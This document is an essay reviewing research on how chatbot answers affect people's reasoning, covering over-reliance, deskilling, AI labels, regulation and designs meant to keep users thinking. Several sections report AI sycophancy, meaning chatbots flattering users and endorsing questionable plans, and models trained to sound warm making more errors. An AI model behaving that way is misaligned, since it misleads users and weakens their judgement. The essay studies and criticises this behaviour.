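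Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a user who checks would catch half of its mistakes, checking changes the outcome in one case out of 40. That is hardly worth a minute of checking for a pub quiz answer, but it is for a dose of medicine. Accepting every answer because the AI is usually right may therefore be a good choice in most cases but a very bad one in a few.

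This reasoning makes it hard to tell whether people who follow an AI are thinking less or dividing up the work efficiently. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to avoid this problem by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in writing, so the language model mostly made them up. Participants could always answer "I don't know", a response that Shaw and Nave's experiments did not measure.

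In the first experiment, people without AI gave that answer to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% of people who could consult the AI. The third experiment, shown in the table below, added a confidence rating. Some of its participants also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
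|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When money was at stake, people consulted the AI a little less and answered more accurately, but they still almost never said "I don't know." In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. With no money at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

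Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was bad. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI gets wrong, and most people have found that chatbots answer factual questions well. With these stakes, answering is the better choice whenever a person is more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI rated their confidence at about 74, so if that figure is read as a probability, answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was overestimating how likely they were to be right, and the experiments show how easily a fluent answer can lead people to do that.

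The results are still some of the clearest evidence that AI answers suppress doubt. To say "I don't know", people have to notice that they lack grounds for an answer, which is closer to reflection than getting a puzzle right. But people can also say it to avoid effort, and a wrong guess about a film does little harm. The loss of accuracy is weak evidence about the best chatbots, because the experiments used a model called Step 3.5 Flash, whereas GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

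### Whether a warm tone adds to reliance

None of these experiments varied the AI's tone. They show that people accept many wrong answers when given them ready-made, even without any special display of empathy. Empathic wording might lead people to accept even more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when an AI seems human, people credit it with the abilities that judging and reasoning require, which makes deferring to it seem reasonable. This proposed mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment that changes the tone, keeps the answers the same and counts how many wrong ones people accept.

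In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report such an experiment with 199 people. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one, which gave the same answers with emotional words and emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

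The odds of people agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. However, the data are compatible with anything from a very small increase in the odds to nearly a fourfold one.

The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. However, warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement with right answers as on agreement with wrong ones. For right answers, the odds of agreement were 1.9 times as high. That result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers), but the two estimates are too similar to suggest that warmth worked differently in the two cases. More likely, warmth made people somewhat readier to agree with whatever the chatbot answered, which would raise over-reliance and lower under-reliance at the same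 time.

Warmth did not significantly change accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that people who rejected its wrong answer still had to choose among three options, only one of which was right. The analysis also adjusted for factors that warmth could have changed, such as how difficult people thought the question was for the chatbot, which can distort the estimate of warmth's effect. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one), so the difference in tone was also modest.

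Tone also did not significantly affect whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants looking at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is consistent with trust leading people to accept both right and wrong answers.

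Yazan and colleagues describe their finding as the first evidence that warmth influences reliance in this indirect way, so there is very little evidence for a direct effect of tone. In related work they cite, Takayanagi and others (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. A 2024 experiment by Kim and others, unrelated to the one on partisan chatbots, tested the effects of an AI expressing uncertainty about medical questions. People with access to the AI looked things up less and gave fewer correct answers than people without it. That comparison shows the effect of having access to an AI, but not how much the uncertain wording changed the results.

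Sun and Wang's chatbot experiment on driverless cars also had trust as its main outcome. Agreeing with users raised their trust only if the chatbot gave no compliments, apparently because of how authentic it seemed. When its tone was neutral, people found the chatbot more authentic if it came round to their view than if it kept presenting both sides (4.09 vs. 3.71 on a seven-point scale), but when it complimented them, they found it less authentic if it came round (3.55 vs. 4.03).

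Participants' comments fit this pattern. Many who used the agreeing, complimentary chatbot found it too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man". One who used the agreeing, neutral chatbot doubted that it agreed because it was programmed to, writing, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". People may therefore discount a chatbot's agreement when it flatters them, but mistake it for independent judgement when its tone is neutral. In an exploratory comparison, people's initial views stayed the same or hardened in 72.9% of cases after chatting with the agreeing, neutral chatbot, and in 57.1% after chatting with the balanced, neutral one. Overall, attitudes did not change significantly.

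The experiment is weaker evidence about tone than about agreement, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and praise, and the neutral one 4.81. The experiment also can't measure over-reliance, because it dealt with opinions about driverless cars and included no planted mistakes for participants to accept. Higher trust probably leads people to accept more AI answers. Shaw and Nave's participants with higher trust did accept more, but that is a correlation.

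A general tendency to see human traits in machines does not seem to have much effect on how much people rely on AI. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) predicted that people with a stronger tendency would rely more on the language models in the study, but found correlations close to zero (between −0.04 and 0.02). Reliance may depend more on the situation, such as how well the AI seems to be doing the task, than on the person's disposition. This agrees with the earlier finding that a chatbot's apparent competence affects trust far more than its warmth does.

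Warmth could also lead people to accept more mistakes without making them any less careful. The models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to sound warm made 7.4 more errors per 100 plain questions than the originals. If users accepted 80% of wrong answers whatever the tone, as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would accept about

7.4 × 0.8 ≈ 6

more mistakes per 100 questions. The real number could be quite different, since the 80% comes from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The over-reliance rate would not reveal the problem, because it would stay at 80% while the number of wrong answers grew.

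## Whether repeated use changes habits of thought

The experiments with planted mistakes recorded what people did while an AI was available, so they can't show whether people's thinking stays different after they close the chat. Suppose the user with the wedding dilemma consults a chatbot about every family quarrel for a year. During a chat, the user may accept the chatbot's verdict without considering the sister's side. Just afterwards, the user may have less patience with a hard problem because the last few answers came so easily. After a year, the user may have stopped considering the other side of a quarrel even without a chatbot, and only this last effect would be a lasting habit of thought.

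Doing worse without AI is not enough to establish such a habit. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, distinguish a changed person from a missing tool. Someone who loses a phone full of numbers can't ring anybody, but their memory may be as good as ever. Comparing people with their own earlier selves can also mislead, since people who don't use AI change too as they practise. If AI users' scores rise from 60 to 65 while other people's rise from 60 to 75, the AI users have improved but are still 10 points below where they might have been. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore compare people with two different histories, the same length of time after each ended:

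effect after time *t* = average score *t* after one history of use − average score *t* after the other.

Strong evidence that repeated use changes habits of thought would come from randomly assigning people to use conversational AI for months, then taking it away and testing their thinking some weeks later. The closest study had only 18 people in its final session.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

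The main evidence on repeated sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports a three-week experiment and the single-session studies that led to it. In the first single-session study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Those rating a person wanted understanding and care (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) much more than those rating an AI did. Both groups wanted practical advice about equally. Yet a sycophantic chatbot turned out to be good at making people feel cared for and validated, the kinds of support they mainly wanted from other people.

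The 592 people mentioned earlier, who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, also imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand than those who had used the neutral one (*d* = 0.18). The researchers measured this expectation just after the chatbot was used and did not observe the conversation with that person.

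In the three-week experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week. The researchers chose situations, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where the person's plan was questionable, so uncritical support could do harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, and none could remember earlier conversations.

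Of the measures taken after each session, only people's feeling of being understood rose over the three weeks. It rose a little with the neutral chatbot, but it started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. People did not become more certain of their own perspective. The models of delusional spirals predict growing certainty, but they describe one long conversation about one question, whereas these conversations started afresh each time.

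Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to people close to them. They still preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). With the sycophantic chatbot, they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask people. This matters for reflection because friends and relatives may object or know things the user left out. However, the shift appeared early and then persisted, so it looks more like a quick change of preference than a habit that strengthened with use.

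Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions, though they spent no less time with other people. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot group. With a difference of this size (*d* = 0.20), a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

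The researchers think people were less satisfied because the chatbot had come to rival their friends and family at making them feel understood. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic one, this gap was only 0.13 points. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through such an intermediate step:

indirect effect = effect of the chatbot on the gap × effect of the gap on satisfaction.

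The result was −0.079 points, or 41% of the total difference in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the chatbot explained the difference only when the analysis also included how much participants felt understood by people.

Mediation results like this one are weaker evidence than the experiment's main comparisons. The researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not how understood people felt, so the second part of the product, the link between feeling understood and satisfaction, is a correlation. Someone who had argued with friends that month might feel both less understood by them and less satisfied, whatever the chatbot did. The rest of the effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but it made up more than half of the estimate, so other causes may well contribute.

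In a similar analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift towards asking the AI for advice, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good for 34%. These shares add up to 141% because the three experiences overlap, so they don't measure how much each one mattered separately. Certainty did not explain the shift, so people seem to have valued the sycophantic chatbot for how the conversations felt rather than for settling their doubts.

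The most direct evidence on habits of thought is that intellectual humility did not differ between the sycophantic and neutral groups (*d* = 0.01). With roughly 340 people in each group, the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction, so three weeks of agreement probably did not make people much less humble. But the study measured humility with a questionnaire, which is a weak test. Feeling understood by another person tends to make people more humble, but the sycophantic chatbot did not make people more humble than the neutral one did.

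These results compare one chatbot with another, so they would not reveal any habit that chatbots in general encourage. The measurements also stopped at the end of the three weeks, so they don't show whether the changes lasted. People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. Acting on such advice could affect a relationship even after any change in the user's thinking has faded.

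A four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, published in 2025, also followed people over time, but it examined emotional use of ChatGPT and well-being rather than reasoning. The three-week study cites this trial as consistent with its own finding that the sycophantic chatbot affected users' emotional well-being no differently from the other two chatbots.

### Working alone after help from an AI

Ready-made answers might weaken later thinking even when they are correct and come without flattery. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, some participants could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The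 researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each took at most about 15 minutes. The table shows results for the final three questions, which all participants answered without help.

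| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If those 43 people had been kept and had failed all three final problems, the control group's average would have been about 54%, and the gap would have vanished. Liu and colleagues point out this problem.

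In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy problems before introducing the AI, and excluded only people who got all three wrong or failed an attention check. This removed about 12 to 13% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap shrank to six points (*d* = −0.20), or roughly one fewer right answer for every five or six people. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was about seven points. The second experiment gives the better estimate of the effect, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

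The evidence that people give up more easily is mixed. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second (*p* = 0.24), which was the largest and corrected the flaw in the first. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so giving up may explain part of the lower scores. But in the second experiment, people who had used the AI also solved slightly fewer of the problems they attempted (79% vs. 83%).

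Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do. Their experiments tested neither explanation, and a simpler one is that the AI group had less practice. The control group had worked through the earlier fraction problems, while many in the AI group had copied the answers. One of the three final problems had also appeared earlier in the session, which favoured anyone who had worked it out the first time. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made anyone forget how fractions work, so the AI group may have failed to improve rather than lost ability.

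A similar experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), found no significant effect. Its participants also practised fractions, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a test alone. Those who had used the ordinary assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and those who had practised without AI solved 65%, a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. With around 140 people in each group, the true effect could still be as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

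The assistant's behaviour may also explain the weaker result. It gave guidance by default and complete answers only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of people with the ordinary assistant ever asked for one. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, 61% of people with AI access said they had used it mainly to get answers.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

If lost practice is the cause, how people use an AI should matter more than whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI use that preserves the thinking needed for learning from use that replaces it. At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. The table compares their answers with their results on the final problems.

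| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group (no AI) | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for answers did worse than those who asked for hints, and also skipped more. If they did worse because they copied the answers, cognitive surrender can make people miss out on practice even when every answer they accept is right.

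However, people chose how to use the AI. The groups did not differ significantly on the easy problems, but three simple questions are a weak test of skill or motivation. People who ignored the AI worked without help, as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems compared with the control group's 77%. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. Similar differences could explain some or all of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

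Maier and colleagues found the same pattern, and its cause is just as uncertain. People's odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for each additional 10 percentage points of practice problems on which they requested a full answer. People who were less confident, or who liked effortful thinking less, requested more answers and also did worse on the test. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a course on mathematical proofs, students with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more, and those who sent it more messages scored lower on the next exam. Heavy use may have harmed these students' learning, but struggling students also have more reason to ask for help.

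### Surveys and brain recordings

The same problem affects surveys of people who already use AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly described 936 tasks they had done with it. They reported thinking critically in 59% of these tasks. They were less likely to report it when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to report it when they were more confident in their own ability.

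Participants were recalling how they thought while using AI, so their answers can't show that anyone's thinking changed. Checking less when the AI is good at a task can also be sensible. Lee and colleagues note that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have judged it carefully first. Many participants described checking the AI's work against other sources or the requirements of the job, so part of their effort had moved from producing work to inspecting it.

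Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that frequent AI users had lower critical thinking scores. A statistical analysis linked this to cognitive offloading. Younger people depended more on AI and scored lower in critical thinking. But a correlation measured at one time can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. People who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more, as some of Maier and colleagues' participants did.

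Education may also confound the result. In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* replaced a table that had been printed twice by mistake and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. In the new table, education level accounts for about 86% of the variation in "deep thinking activities", and age for about 7%. Surveys rarely find that one background factor explains so much, which is a reason to be cautious about the data. If the figure is right, even a modest link between education and AI use could produce much of the apparent effect of AI.

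Choudhuri and others surveyed 299 science and engineering students and found that those who routinely used and trusted AI tended to reflect less, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). They propose a cycle in which delegating work to AI weakens students' ability to do it alone, which leads them to delegate more. The same correlation would appear if weaker students delegated more from the start, so testing for a cycle requires following students over time.

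Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) followed 54 people over four months in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The participants wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different parts of the scalp are related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Members of this group also had trouble quoting their own essays and felt less ownership of them.

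Those results describe people during use or just after it. The evidence for a lasting change comes from a fourth session, in which 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided, or the reverse. Those who had used ChatGPT showed reduced brain connectivity in some frequency bands when they wrote alone. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign of under-engagement, and used the term "cognitive debt" for the possible harm of relying on AI.

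Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, consider these conclusions too strong. They calculate that such a design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the original paper does not clearly explain how the results were corrected for this. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 significant results by chance alone. Lower connectivity may also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, so it does not by itself show that people were thinking less.

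In the fourth session, participants wrote about topics they had already covered, and no group kept the same tool, so familiarity with the topic could also have affected the results. The people who had used ChatGPT had spent three sessions practising a different task from writing without help. Trouble quoting an essay is also unsurprising when ChatGPT helped to write it. People who had used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who had used no tool, which counts against the idea that help from every kind of tool weakens memory.

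### Longer periods of use

Records from ordinary teaching and work cover much longer periods. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. In medicine, after months of working with AI, experienced doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without it. Both findings concern performance without AI after long use, so they are more relevant to habits than a 15-minute experiment. But these students and doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other changes over the same period may have contributed to the declines.

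A classroom experiment by Bastani and others avoided that problem. High-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later exam without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that the estimated harm becomes uncertain when the analysis accounts for the fact that students in the same class tend to have similar results. Because of this similarity, a few dozen classes provide less information than their hundreds of students suggest.

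People can also repeat an AI's particular mistakes after they stop using it. In an experiment on medical training that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe, trainees who had received advice from a biased AI repeated its systematic error when they later made decisions alone. They were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right. The experiment did not test personal advice, but if the same thing happens there, someone who often hears a chatbot take their side might go on judging quarrels in the same one-sided way without it.

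Other effects that outlast a conversation are beneficial. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote better unaided after practising with AI, and another in which a personalized AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, those people still held fewer misconceptions than people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The AI improved their thinking by disagreeing with them, which a sycophantic AI would not have done.

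*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that earlier tools give little reason to expect a general decline in thinking. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills, including problem-solving. People who use more digital technology also have a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although this may be because healthier people find technology easier to use. The calculator findings are less reassuring about personal judgement than about arithmetic, because calculator users still decide which sum to do and what the answer means, whereas chatbot users can also hand over decisions such as whether a forgotten birthday is a good enough reason to miss a wedding.

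## Designs meant to keep users thinking

If chatbots can remove what would prompt users to reconsider, designers may be able to restore it. They can show the user with the wedding dilemma a notice that no person is behind the sympathetic words, or withhold the chatbot's verdict until the user has written one down. They can also have the chatbot ask what the sister might say, or disagree with the user. Researchers have tested a version of each design, though mostly on facts, puzzles and public policy rather than on quarrels.

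### Telling users they are talking to an AI

Notices are easy to add, and two US states already require them for "companion chatbots". California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines these as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

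Under California's SB 243, most users must be told they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Someone who knows what ChatGPT is may never see this notice. The rules for minors were stricter, but California replaced them in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who had used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. The table covers both California laws and New York's rule, from the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025).

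| Law | Who must get an AI notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled | Not specified |
| California, SB 243, until the end of 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | Always, with a reminder at least every three hours |
| California, Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Children, on services that admit them | Repeatedly during long conversations |
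| New York | All users | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |

The amended text drops the old rules for minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but the new notices don't start until July, so apparently neither applies for six months.

Supporters expect reminders that a chatbot is an AI to do more than inform users. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. But a reminder could weaken attachment without making anyone check the chatbot's advice. In the experiments on personal conflicts, neither an AI label nor a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI measurably changed people's judgement.

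A larger test on public policy had the same result. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

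The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Views moved 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. So the label probably removed no more than about 18% of the messages' effect, and perhaps none. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Older people were somewhat less persuaded by messages with an AI label than by messages with a human one, but no other group reacted differently.

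The word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plain AI label would cause. People who ignored the label weren't necessarily reasoning badly, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, and a sound argument for paying athletes is still sound if a machine wrote it.

Labels affect belief more when knowing the source helps people judge whether the content is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flood isn't evidence that there was a flood if AI made it. Personal advice is more like the policy messages, because knowing that a chatbot wrote the advice doesn't help the user judge whether staying away from the wedding is fair.

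Some earlier studies seemed more favourable to labels. In one, described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a political message don't reliably predict whether it changes minds, so they measured support directly.

Reminders could also hurt the people they are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes an opinion paper, not a trial, by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague. They argue that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot will gain little from being told what it is, and that the reminder may deepen the distress of someone already isolated. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if they are carefully designed and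 timed.

A more informative notice would describe the chatbot's bias instead of saying that it is an AI. Simulated users who knew that a bot might be sycophantic were much harder to mislead, but real users who saw such a warning hardly changed their views. The simulated users had many rounds to work out how biased the bot was, and a warning doesn't give real users that practice.

### Making users answer first

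Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to keep people thinking when an AI advises them. In the experiment, which predates ChatGPT, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

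People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An interface can make people pause but can't make them think during the pause, and the designs helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. This is a limitation because people who dislike effortful thinking followed more of the AI's mistakes in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

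Tests with language models have been less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and pictures from which to estimate a number. Everyone answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice, and giving the model's reasoning without the final answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but mostly did not help people judge when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people grew more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting its advice.

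General wariness can easily cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a design makes users reject five of its ten mistakes but also ten of its right answers. Users then gain at most five right answers and lose ten. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and feedback led people to reject more mistakes without rejecting more right answers, but ordinary users seldom find out promptly whether a chatbot was right.

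Time is a further cost. If a pause catches a mistake only once in 40 questions, a half-minute wait each time costs the user

40 × 0.5 = 20 minutes

for each mistake caught. The sensible design would save the delay for questions where a mistake is expensive, which requires the software to recognize them.

With personal advice, unlike puzzles, a user who types "I think staying away is fair" before asking for the chatbot's view gives it an opinion to agree with. In the audit of SycEval, models followed the user much more often when the user had named an answer. Committing to a view first may therefore protect the user from being swayed by the chatbot's first answer, but also make that answer worse. The obvious fix, which still needs testing, is to have the user write down a verdict and the best reason against it somewhere the model can't see.

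### Changing what the chatbot says

A chatbot can leave the last step of an argument to the user by asking a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 204 people short arguments on divisive topics, some of them logically flawed. An AI either explained whether the reason supported the conclusion or turned the same point into a question. If a user argued that a friend doesn't care because she forgot a birthday, the explanation would be "Forgetting one birthday doesn't show that she doesn't care," and the question would be "If she forgot one birthday, does it follow that she doesn't care?" People who got questions were better at recognizing flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help.

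The AI in that experiment was always right, so its questions always pointed to a real flaw. A sycophantic chatbot can also ask questions, but one like "Don't you deserve better than this?" steers the user as much as a verdict would. The benefit probably depends on whether the question directs the user to the weak part of their argument. In learning, the form of help seems to matter. Liu and colleagues' participants who asked for hints later did better without the AI than those who asked for answers, though participants chose how to use it.

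Explaining an answer is not a reliable substitute for asking the user questions. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and others found that explanations made people accept more of a model's answers, both right and wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reply gave sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. Sources let users check an answer outside the chatbot, but a user who describes a quarrel with her sister has no published source to check. The nearest equivalent would be for the chatbot to suggest asking the sister.

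From July 2027, Adam's Law will also regulate what chatbots say to children. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from

- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
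- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

These four rules target apparent empathy and flattery, and they go well beyond a notice. But they don't address calm agreement. If a chatbot told a 15-year-old in two neutral sentences that skipping the wedding is fair, without praising her or claiming to feel for her, none of the rules would clearly apply. In the experiments on personal conflicts, endorsement changed people's judgement, and a warm tone had no detectable additional effect.

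The law's less conspicuous limit on memory may do more to reduce unwarranted agreement. By default, chatbots must not carry earlier conversations with children into new ones, although operators can exempt users aged 16 or older if they add safeguards. Even a short user profile tends to increase unwarranted agreement, so limiting memory might make chatbots a little less likely to take the child's side. The law also limits use to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings.

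Developers can also train or instruct a model to agree with users less. Most evidence for this approach comes from benchmarks, which show that the model's answers improve but not whether users think better. Naveed and Fain did test an "objective" chatbot on people. Participants trusted it less than the ordinary version and didn't revise their policy opinions significantly more often. Reducing sycophancy removes a bad influence on users' reasoning but doesn't necessarily prompt them to reason.

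### Chatbots that argue back

In the best-known case of a chatbot improving people's beliefs, the chatbot openly disagreed with them. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

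Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the fall was just as large two months later. A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64, so many participants still leaned towards believing, but about a quarter ended below 50. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

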